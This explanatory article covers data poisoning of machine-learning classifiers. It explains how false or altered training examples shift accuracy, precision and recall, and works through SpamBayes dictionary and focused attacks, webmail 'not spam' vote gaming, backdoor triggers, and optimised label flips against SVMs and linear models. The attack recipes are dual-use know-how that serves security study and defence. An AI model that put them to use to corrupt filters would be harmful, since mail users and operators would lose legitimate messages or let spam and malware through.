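# How poisoned training data degrades a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall, and the decisions that rest on them

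## What a classifier learns and how its mistakes are counted

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes: emails into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, scans into disease and no disease. A training algorithm learns the sorting rule from examples already labeled with a class, so the quality of the rule depends on the examples. In data poisoning, someone adds false examples to the training set or alters existing ones so that the algorithm learns a false rule.

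*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned models that handle malware, images, text, and medical and financial records. Some of these attacks make a classifier worse at everything, while others do almost all their damage on one kind of input. Whether anyone notices this narrower damage depends on how they count the classifier's mistakes.

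### From examples to a threshold

A training example pairs a description of a case with a label that names its class. The description is made up of features, such as the words of an email or the pixels of an image. When there are two classes, the positive class is the one the classifier is meant to find, such as spam, malware or disease, and everything else is negative.

Training is a search through a family of possible rules, for example all the ways of putting weights on the words of an email. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the usual recipe, which is to pick the rule that minimises

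(sum of the loss over all training examples) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

The loss penalises each prediction that disagrees with its label. The complexity term keeps the algorithm from memorising the examples, and λ sets that term's weight. The formula compares predictions with the labels, not with the truth about each case.

Many classifiers put out a number p between 0 and 1, an estimated probability that the case is positive. It's easy to see where that number comes from. Suppose n training examples look alike to the model and k of them carry a positive label. The most common loss charges −log p for every positive label and −log(1 − p) for every negative one, so the total penalty on the group is

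−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

and this is smallest at p = k/n. In other words, the model learns the share of positive labels among similar examples, and it learns that share whether or not the labels are true. (Real models only approximate this, because cases that look different share the same weights. Some put out a score that isn't a probability at all.)

A classifier turns its estimates into decisions by flagging every case whose estimated probability is above a threshold. If the estimates are right, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest mistakes, because above 0.5 a flag is more often right than wrong. Operators choose other thresholds when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. SpamBayes, the spam filter attacked in Nelson, Barreno and colleagues' *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, has two thresholds by default. It files mail with a score up to 0.15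 as legitimate and mail above 0.9 as spam, and marks everything between as "unsure". By shifting the estimates, poisoned data can have the same effect as moving a threshold, even though the threshold itself stays the same.

All of this assumes that future cases resemble the training cases. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, and an attacker who writes part of the training data can break it.

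### The screening example

In an invented set of 10,000 cases, 1,000 are truly positive, so the base rate (the share of cases that are truly positive) is 10%. The classifier's features divide the cases into four groups but don't distinguish between cases within a group.

| Group | Cases | Truly positive | Share positive | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 540 | 90% | yes |
| B | 400 | 240 | 60% | yes |
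| C | 400 | 160 | 40% | no |
| D | 8,600 | 60 | 0.7% | no |

With honest labels, the model's estimated probability for each group is the share in the fourth column. It flags groups A and B, 1,000 cases in all, and each of the 10,000 cases then falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 780 true positives (TP) | 220 false negatives (FN) |
| Truly negative | 220 false positives (FP) | 8,780 true negatives (TN) |

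This is about as well as any classifier could do with these features. Flagging group C as well would catch 160 more positives but add 240 false alarms. The remaining mistakes come from cases that have similar features but belong to different classes.

The standard measures are all ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 95.6% |
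| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 78% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 78% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 78% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.4% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 22% |
| Balanced error | (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2 | 12.2% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. A program that flagged nothing would get all 9,000 negatives right and score 90%, so the classifier's 95.6% is only 5.6 points higher. Balanced error gives the two classes equal weight whatever their sizes, and the program that flags nothing scores 50% on it, the same as a coin toss.

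Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and it matters most to the people who have to follow up on those cases. Recall is the share of true positives that the classifier flags. In screening for a disease, recall matters most to the patients who have it, 22% of whom the classifier misses here. Medicine calls precision positive predictive value and recall sensitivity. Precision and recall are equal in this example because there are as many false positives as false negatives. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a classifier with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%.

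Precision, unlike recall, also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, were applied to a different population of 10,000 with only 100 positives. It would flag 78 of them along with 242 negatives, and precision would fall to 24% although the model hadn't changed. A drop in precision is therefore weak evidence of poisoning until someone has checked that the population is the same.

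AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well the model ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A positive in group A outscores the 8,940 negatives in the other three groups and ties with the 60 in its own. Repeating this count for the positives in every group gives an AUC of 0.957. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so AUC doesn't depend on which threshold the operator sets.

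With more than two classes, one can treat each class in turn as the positive one, compute its precision, recall and F1, and take the macro average of each measure, which weights all classes equally so that small classes count as much as large ones. In the screening example, recall is 78% for the positive class and 97.6% for the negative class, so macro-recall is 87.8%, which equals one minus the balanced error. With ten classes, however, each class contributes only a tenth of the average, so very poor performance on one class may lower it only slightly.

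All of these figures require a clean test set, one whose labels are known to be right. If the test set has the same false labels as the training data, a model's predictions count as correct when they follow the false rule it learned.

### What counts as poisoned data

Poisoned data are training examples that someone has added or altered so that the model learns something false. The poisoning rate is their share of the training set. They come in several forms, which can overlap:

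- Random label flips. The attacker picks examples at random and replaces their labels with wrong ones, leaving the content as it was.
- Flips in one class. The attacker relabels only positives, or mostly positives, or the reverse. Two flip rates describe this: ρ₊ is the share of true positives relabelled negative, and ρ₋ the share of true negatives relabelled positive.
- Inserted examples. The attacker contributes new cases and may have no say over their labels. Nelson and colleagues assume that the victim trains on all attack emails as spam, which is what they are.
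- Altered examples with correct labels, known as clean-label poisoning. The attacker changes the content slightly, and a person checking the label would still agree with it.
- Backdoors. The attacker puts a mark, the trigger, on some training examples and usually gives them a label of their choosing. The model learns to give that label whenever the trigger is present.

Clean-label poisoning is the realistic form of attack in some fields. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers. Anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect suspicious software, and antivirus programs then label it. Other attackers can reach the content through the web. *SAGE* (2026) recounts that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% (40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

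An annotator who mistakenly marks a malignant scan as benign has flipped a label just as an attacker might, and the training algorithm treats the two flips identically. Honest mistakes fall where cases are hard to judge or the labelling instructions are poor, whereas an attacker can choose the flips that do the most harm. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful ones, although finding the worst set is computationally intractable (NP-hard) and attackers have to settle for approximations. Experiments with random flips are therefore a fair guide to the effects of sloppy labelling, but they probably understate what a deliberate attacker could do with the same number of labels.

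Poisoning also differs from evasion, which means tricking a finished model. A spammer who misspells suspicious words evades the filter without changing how it treats anyone else's mail. Barreno and colleagues describe how the same spammer could use poisoning. Before a campaign to sell watches, he sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The filter retrains and comes to associate those words with legitimate mail. He then sends the real pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The two messages are identical to a filter that looks at single words and ignores their order. A backdoor needs both kinds of access, since the attacker must plant the trigger during training and show it again later.

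### Sorting attacks by the errors they cause

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise errors in general, while targeted poisoning aims at one class, group or input. Backdoors are targeted in this broad sense because they affect only inputs with the trigger, though Cinà and colleagues treat them as a separate category. Barreno and colleagues call the distinction between indiscriminate and targeted attacks a spectrum. An attack on everyone over 70 falls somewhere in the middle.

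The two ends of that spectrum affect the measures above very differently. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. With logistic regression, a standard linear model, randomly flipping 5% of the labels cut accuracy from 90.05% to 87.65%. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square on the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images and labelled those images as zeros. Accuracy was then 90.10%, one more correct image than with the clean model. But when they stamped the square on test images of other digits, the model classified 98.6% of them as zeros. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases that receive the attacker's chosen label. The trigger was easy to learn, though, because handwritten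 digits rarely reach the corner of the image.

Attacks also differ in which kind of error the attacker wants, and Barreno and colleagues distinguish them with two terms borrowed from computer security. An integrity attack causes false negatives, so harmful cases get past the classifier. An availability attack usually causes false positives, so the classifier blocks harmless cases and people lose the use of the system. For example, poisoned mail can make a spam filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. In their scheme, either kind of attack can be targeted or untargeted. Nelson and colleagues, for instance, describe a targeted availability attack in which a contractor poisons a filter so that a competitor's bid never reaches the client.

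NIST uses the terms "availability" and "integrity" differently. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's access to a working system, and an integrity attack as one that makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. In their classification of poisoning, inspired by Cinà and colleagues, indiscriminate damage counts as an availability attack, while targeted poisoning and backdoors count as integrity attacks. The distinction no longer depends on whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. For example, they list under availability an attack on detectors in industrial control systems, in which the attacker imitates corrupted sensor signals during training so that real attacks later go undetected. Because those missed attacks are false negatives, this would be an integrity attack under the older scheme.

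| What the attacker achieves | Errors | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail in general lands in the spam folder | many false positives | availability | availability |
| A competitor's bid lands in the spam folder | few false positives | availability | integrity |
| One planned spam message gets through | few false negatives | integrity | integrity |
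| A detector misses attacks in general | many false negatives | integrity | availability |

The change is reasonable because NIST's definitions also have to cover classifiers with more than two classes. Barreno and colleagues considered only two, where every mistake is either a false alarm or a miss. A road-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign has made neither or both, depending on which signs one counts as positive. The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the term "availability attack" whether to expect lower precision or lower recall.

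The 2025 edition is still the latest final version. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which are software that acts on its own to pursue a goal. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December.

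## How poisoned mail teaches a spam filter to block real messages

The spam filter SpamBayes judges an email by its words and similar fragments, such as parts of headers and web addresses. It scores each word using simple counts, so anyone can trace by hand how a poisoned message in the training set sends a real email to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues chose it because it relied on machine learning alone and had over 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail it has received, so an attacker can poison the training set just by sending email.

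### From word counts to a verdict

A word's raw score compares how common it is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail:

raw score = s / (s + h)

Here, s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate training messages that do. The score is 1 for a word found only in spam, 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 for a word equally common in both. Repeating a word within one message does not change its score.

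Raw scores are unreliable for words the filter has hardly seen, so SpamBayes pulls them towards a neutral guess:

smoothed score = (c × x + n × raw score) / (c + n)

The guess x is 0.5, n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and c is the weight of the guess. With the default weight of 1, the guess counts as much as one message, so a word seen in a single spam message scores 0.75 instead of 1. Once a word has appeared in about ten messages, smoothing has little effect.

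To classify a new email, SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes up to 150 of the rest, starting with those furthest from 0.5. It combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent significance tests. If f is the smoothed score of each word and m is the number of words used, then

H = 1 − F(−2 × sum of log f)

S = 1 − F(−2 × sum of log(1 − f))

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

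where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. H is close to 0 if the email has more low-scoring words than chance would explain, and S is close to 0 if it has more high-scoring ones. A message score near 0 therefore means legitimate mail and a score near 1 means spam. SpamBayes compares this score with the cut-offs given earlier, 0.15 and 0.9. An email with strong evidence on both sides has H and S both near 0, so it scores about 0.5 and ends up as "unsure".

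Each word's score depends only on the messages that contain it and on the total numbers of spam and legitimate messages. An attacker can therefore put thousands of unrelated words into one email and raise the scores of nearly all of them.

### What 101 messages do to a word

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 101 more, about 1% of the total. The added messages all contain a certain word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The effect depends on how often the word appeared in the original messages.

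| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A client's name | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| A name the filter has never seen | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |

The common word was in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam. The attack raises the spam figure to only about 3%, so the word still counts as evidence of legitimate mail. The client's name is now in 2% of spam but only 0.2% of legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as a strong sign of spam.

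It would take 501 attack messages to push the common word above 0.5, but only 11 for the client's name. Smoothing doesn't help much, since the client's name still goes from 0.05 to 0.90. The name the filter had never seen is even easier to move. The attack raises its smoothed score from 0.5, where SpamBayes would have ignored it, to 0.995.

A spam filter is especially vulnerable to poisoning through rare personal words, such as the names of clients, colleagues and projects. These names almost never occur in spam, so the filter treats them as strong evidence that a message is real. But it has learned each name from very few messages, and an attacker can outnumber those with only a handful. The hard part for the attacker is knowing which names to use.

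The effect on a whole email depends on how many of its words are rare. An email from the client might contain ten words that count toward its message score, six as common as the first word in the table and four as rare as the client's name. The attack raises that score from 0.00 to 0.60, so the filter marks the email "unsure". If seven of the ten words are rare, the score after the attack is 0.97 and the email goes to the spam folder.

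### Sending the whole dictionary

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can include every word of it in the attack emails. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. In one version, each attack email contained all 98,568 words from the dictionary of Aspell, a spelling checker. In another, it contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The researchers also simulated an email containing every possible word, to see how bad the damage could get.

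The researchers took their mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the email of the energy company Enron. They drew 10,000-message inboxes from it, each half spam, and tested the poisoned filters on messages kept out of training.

With 101 attack emails in the training set, the Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A later version of the study gives exact rates for each attack with the same number of emails: 37% for a list of 90,000 Usenet words, 19% for a list of 25,000 Usenet words, 18% for the Aspell dictionary and 96% for every possible word. The longer Usenet list blocked more legitimate mail than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings, which people also use in real email.

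Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter in this state. People rarely look in their spam folders, so they would miss real messages. The researchers considered an "unsure" verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam verdict, because users then have to search another folder or sort through the doubtful mail in their inbox. A user who gives up and switches the filter off sees all the spam, which may be what the attacker wanted.

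The original graphs show only legitimate mail, because the effect on spam was marginal. The later work includes a full breakdown for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again half spam and with 1% poison. The precision figures here are calculated from that breakdown and count a message as flagged only if the filter marked it as spam.

| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail marked legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked spam | Spam marked spam (recall) | Precision |
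|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% | about 100% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% | 89% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% | 80% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% | 55% |

In these inboxes, the attack made the filter catch more spam. Most of the spam that the filter had labeled "unsure" moved to the spam folder, because the attack raised the scores of words in spam too. An operator who tracked only recall would think the filter had improved. Precision and recall often move in opposite directions like this in other classifiers too. The damage to legitimate mail was also greater than in the larger inboxes, perhaps because more words are rare in a small inbox. However, the researchers saw little difference between inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

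The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set in the Usenet version and 7 times as many in the Aspell version, so more than 85% of the text in the training set came from attack emails. Emails of that size are easy to spot, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 words.

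The amount of text involved doesn't make the attack harmless. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain each word, so the attacker needs long emails only to cover many words at once. With the list of 25,000 Usenet words, attack emails making up 2% of the training messages added only 1.8 times as much text as the original set contained. At 1%, that list did as much damage as the full Aspell dictionary. An attacker could also split a dictionary across more emails of ordinary length.

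### Blocking one particular email

An attacker who knows roughly what an email will say needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. The contractor who wants to block a rival's bid, for example, would send emails containing words likely to appear in it, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. A few messages can turn such rare, personal words into signs of spam.

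The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who had a fixed chance of guessing each word of the target. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, 60% of the targets changed class. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

The later experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the target's words and used only targets of more than 100 words. When the attacker knew half the words, 101 attack emails in an inbox of 10,000 made the filter misclassify over 90% of the targets. The original test may therefore have understated the danger to longer emails, such as a detailed bid.

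How much of the target email the attacker knows also affects where it ends up. In the smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison, an attacker who knew 30% of the words got 65% of the targets marked "unsure" but only 5% marked as spam. When the attacker knew 90% of the words, 79% of the targets went to spam and the rest were "unsure". A recipient who checks the "unsure" folder would still find most of the emails that a poorly informed attacker tried to block.

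Focused attacks are hard to notice because they barely affect other mail. Words that aren't in the attack emails become slightly less suspicious, since there is now more spam without them. If the 101 messages in the earlier example had left out the common word, its score would have dropped from 0.091 to 0.089. When Nelson and colleagues tried rejecting training messages that visibly harmed the filter, they caught every dictionary attack email but had much less success with focused ones.

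### Two earlier experiments with opposite results

People had argued about poisoned spam filters for years before these experiments. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that opinions tended to follow commercial interests. Companies selling other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while a company selling this kind, called Bayesian after the rule of probability behind the word scores, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming, himself from the Bayesian filter project POPFile, reviewed the published evidence and added an experiment.

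In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) used a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and a list of the 1,000 most common English words. They added 102 words drawn at random from the list to every spam message, so each listed word ended up in at least a tenth of the spam. They then trained and tested two versions of a Bayesian filter, one of which kept only the most informative words.

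| Filter | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 84.7% | 67.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Most informative words only | 94.5% | 84.5% | 99.6% | 100% |

These figures imply that the filter that used all words went from blocking about 87 legitimate messages (under 4% of legitimate mail) to blocking about 235 (nearly 10%). Recall was very unlikely to fall in this test, because the test spam also contained the added words.

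Graham-Cumming designed his own attack to get spam delivered. He sent the filter spam messages that each contained a single invented word, such as HLAHEJGE, under the header of a real spam message. Each one increased the total number of spam messages and so reduced the share that contained any given spam word, which made those words weaker evidence of spam. The invented words couldn't make legitimate mail look suspicious, because nobody uses them.

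He trained a standard Bayesian filter on a public corpus and tested it on 10,075 of his own emails, of which 3,417 were spam. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. Recall started at 99.80% and fell below 97% when 341,700 one-word messages were added. The drop let through 101 more spam messages, so it took nearly 3,400 poison messages to get each one through. The false positive rate started at 0.06%, or about four messages, and the improvement he describes was a single message.

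These results are compatible. Both attacks consisted of correctly labeled spam and differed only in their choice of words. Stern and colleagues filled spam with words that also appear in legitimate mail, which made legitimate mail look more like spam and lowered precision. Graham-Cumming lowered recall by using words that nobody uses, which made spam look less like spam.

Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". This was a fair verdict on his own attack, which the operator could stop by deleting rare words or by no longer training the filter on everything it received. He still called for more research so that defenders would find working attacks before spammers did.

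Stern and colleagues were also doubtful about their attack, although a presentation by SpamAssassin (2004), another open-source filter project, listed it as effective. They thought it would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers. Any spammer who left out the common words would get more mail delivered than the others, so each would have a reason to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They also expected filters with a long history of clean training data to change slowly.

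Nelson and colleagues removed several of these obstacles. A single 90,000-word email has the same effect as hundreds of 100-word emails, so one attacker can act alone. The focused attack also has a different motive, since a contractor who blocks a rival's bid benefits regardless of what spammers do. Training the filter on only some mail is not a sufficient defense either. Users who label their training mail by hand will still poison the filter, because they will correctly label the attack emails as spam. If they train only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write emails that the filter gets wrong.

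They also exposed a problem with the remedy that Stern and colleagues had found most promising, which was to trust a word more if strangers would find it hard to guess, as with familiar names. But a competitor might know exactly who will be named in a bid. The remedy would make those names count for more than ordinary words, so poisoning them would do more harm.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, said that the dictionary attack was very similar to one he had published with Stern and Shepherd, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. The Berkeley researchers later published some strange emails, dated 2006 to 2010, that their colleagues had received. These had no sales pitch, and several consisted almost entirely of rare words. They looked like dictionary or focused attacks, but there were far too few of them to poison a large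 mail provider's filter.

### Poisoning through the "not spam" button

Attackers can poison the filter more directly at large mail providers, because users there can correct its classifications. Nelson and colleagues had assumed that attack emails always enter the training set as spam, and noted that an attacker who got them accepted as legitimate could do more. The group's later experiments support this. They combined text from legitimate mail with the header of a planned spam message, and trained SpamBayes on the result as legitimate. When such emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter missed more than 80% of the spam with that header, compared with about 10% before. It still caught ordinary spam almost as well as before.

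Webmail spammers have supplied false labels themselves. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how spammers took over large numbers of webmail accounts and used bots to send spam from them and vote "not spam" on spam the accounts received. According to the paper, this "vote gaming" causes the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers can keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer.

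Gmail has faced the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no error rates, so his account is good evidence that attackers try this but not that they succeed. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a sender-reputation system, so false reports should do less damage there than in a filter that depends entirely on word scores. The Berkeley percentages are for SpamBayes and can't be assumed to apply to a system like Gmail's.

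False reports can also block legitimate mail, even when they aren't malicious. In *Yahoo and their mail filters*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Shein (2009) quotes a complaint from Stefan Molnar, whose company emailed customers with Yahoo, Hotmail and AOL accounts. Molnar wrote that these customers pressed the spam button more often than delete, then complained that the company's emails had stopped arriving and asked for discounts on a sale they had missed. Shein suggested that providers ignore the button until two different customers had reported the same sender within a short time. That would protect a sender from one careless click, but not from a spammer who controls thousands of accounts.

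## How false examples move the decision boundary of a trained model

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so a poisoned email mostly affects the words it contains. Most classifiers fit all their weights together to minimize the total penalty over the training set. A false example adds to that total as long as the classifier's prediction differs from the example's label. The training algorithm reduces this penalty by moving the decision boundary to fit the false example better, until moving it further would add more penalty on the true examples than it would remove on the false one.

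The decision boundary is the line (or surface, with many features) where the estimated probability equals the threshold. When false examples change the model's rule, this boundary moves, and true cases that were close to it can end up on the wrong side.

### The pull of one mislabelled example

Logistic regression multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

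score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training corrects the weights in small steps. With the logarithmic loss introduced earlier, each example changes each weight by

step size × (y − p) × x

where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The term y − p is the gap between the label and the current estimate. If they agree, the gap is close to zero and the example hardly matters. If the model is confident and the label contradicts it, the gap is close to 1, which is as large as it can get.

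For example, suppose a truly positive case has an estimated probability of 0.99 and a feature value of 2, and the step size is 0.1. If the case is correctly labeled, it raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.002. If it is wrongly labeled negative, it lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.198. It would take 99 identical cases with correct labels to cancel that out. The lower weight also changes the estimates for other cases. With this change alone, the estimate for a case with a feature value of 1 drops from 0.52 to 0.47, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags it.

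A false label's pull weakens as the model's estimate moves toward it. Once the estimate has fallen to 0.9, nine correct labels balance one false one. The pulls cancel when the estimate equals the share of positive labels among similar cases, which is the k/n result from the first section. One false label among a thousand similar cases therefore makes little difference in the end, however hard it pulls at first. It does much more harm among rare kinds of cases, where few correct labels pull the other way.

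This sensitivity comes partly from the loss function. If the loss were a count of mistakes, every label the model contradicted would add the same amount. The logarithmic loss is 0.69 when the model gives the label a probability of 50% and 4.6 when it gives 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) reviews earlier proofs that counting mistakes tolerates random label flips at the same rate in both classes, while the logistic loss has no such guarantee. However, a count of mistakes is hard to minimize, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and so doesn't show which direction to adjust them.

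### A boundary halfway between two averages

The weight change also depends on x, the feature value, so an extreme example can change the weight more than an ordinary one with the same gap. A very simple classifier with one feature illustrates how large this effect can be. It computes the average of each class in the training data and puts the boundary midway between the two averages.

Suppose each class has 100 training examples. The negatives average 0, the positives average 10, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. The boundary is at 5, two standard deviations from either average, and the classifier gets 2.3% of each class wrong. An attacker now adds five false examples labelled positive, which make up 2.4% of the enlarged training set. If they all have the value −50, the new positive average is

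(100 × 10 + 5 × (−50)) / 105 = 7.14

and the boundary moves to 3.57. On clean test cases, with equal numbers in each class, the results are:

| Training data | Positive average | Boundary | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 5 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Five false examples at −5 | 9.29 | 4.64 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Five false examples at −50 | 7.14 | 3.57 | 99.5% | about 93% | about 96% |

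The boundary has moved into the negative class, so the classifier catches nearly every positive but also flags 7.7% of the negatives, up from 2.3%.

The rule doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do by making the same five examples more extreme. Each extra unit of distance moves the boundary by another 0.024, and when the five examples are at −200, the two class averages coincide and the classifier can't separate the classes.

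If the operator discards every value below −5, the attacker needs 24 false examples, instead of five, to push the boundary as far as 3.57. This limit removes only about 2% of true negatives. A value of −50 is 20 standard deviations from the negative average, so no genuine example would come near it.

### Searching for the worst example

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

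choose P to maximise L(V, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D + P, θ)

Here D is the clean training set, P is the poison, θ is the model's weights and L is the loss. V is a set of correctly labelled cases on which the attacker measures the damage. The first line is the attacker's choice of poison, usually with limits on how many examples P can contain and how extreme they can be. The second line is the victim's ordinary training. Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to work out what the victim would learn from each candidate P before knowing how much harm it does.

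In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov calculated which way to move a false example to do more harm to a support vector machine (SVM), without retraining it from scratch each time. An SVM is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Examples well clear of the margin have no effect on the boundary. The calculation was possible because small movements of a false example usually shift the SVM's solution smoothly.

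"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests the effect of one false example on classifiers that distinguish two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0), using 100 training images per pair. The attack gives one image the label of the other digit and then alters its pixels step by step. In the runs shown, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The false label alone did much less harm. The alterations made the images look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. For example, the foot of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

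One image in a hundred is a large share for a real training set, and these results came from individual runs. Averaged over repeated runs, the error still grew steadily with the number of attack images, but with a lot of variation. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the training data and can choose the label, and they described the result as a worst case.

SVMs with a straight boundary have the same weakness as the midpoint classifier. The harm a false example could do had no upper limit, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit its distance from the data. In a two-dimensional test, the attack moved the example to the corner of the permitted box. They also tested SVMs with a radial kernel, which gives each example influence mainly over cases close to it. With this kernel, the attacker gains nothing by placing the example far from all the data, because it would then have almost no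 effect.

Attackers who can only change labels face the same problem, except that they choose which labels to flip. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, searched for flipped labels that a retrained model would fit easily but the original model would classify as wrong. Such flips tend to reinforce one another, while random flips largely cancel out. At a poisoning rate of 10%, random flips lowered neural networks' accuracy by about one point on average across ten datasets, and the chosen flips lowered it by between 2 and 12 points. The chosen flips can also be harder to notice. Random flips lowered accuracy on both the training and test data, but on a difficult dataset the chosen flips raised training accuracy, which would make the task look easy to a developer who checked only that figure.

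Changing a handful of training labels may be enough to make a linear classifier misclassify one particular case. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how few labels have to change before some linear rule fits the altered training set and gives a chosen test case the wrong class. In a training set of more than a thousand handwritten digits, relabelling two zeros as fours was enough to do this for another 0. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is no known efficient way to find the smallest set of labels, and their software computes upper and lower bounds on its size instead.

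However, the victim's algorithm may not find such a rule even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that their software had picked out for test digits and retrained the classifier, it gave the wrong answer they wanted only 17% of the time. I would be wary of assuming from the two-label example that an attacker can typically succeed by flipping so few labels.

### Why voting trees dilute scattered flips

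A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, such as whether a file is larger than a certain size. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, where the tree predicts the most common label among the training examples that reached it. Because the tests compare a value with a cut-off, an example at −50 counts no more than one at −5. A flipped label counts as one vote in one leaf, but it can also affect which tests the tree uses.

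Random flips rarely overturn the vote in a large leaf. Suppose a share p of the examples in a leaf is truly positive and someone flips every label with the same probability η. With many examples, the share of positive labels becomes

p′ = (1 − 2η) × p + η

If 80% of the examples in a leaf are positive (p) and 20% of the labels are flipped at random (η), then 68% are labelled positive after the flips (p′), so the leaf still predicts positive. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the majority stays the same for any flip rate below 50%. They also showed that the tree still chooses the same questions. A common way to choose is by Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels are. Random flips shrink the improvement from every possible question by the same factor, (1 − 2η)², so the question that gave the largest improvement before the flips still does.

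These proofs require many examples at each step. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a leaf with three positive examples has a 10% chance of predicting the wrong class, while a leaf with 25 has a chance below 0.1%.

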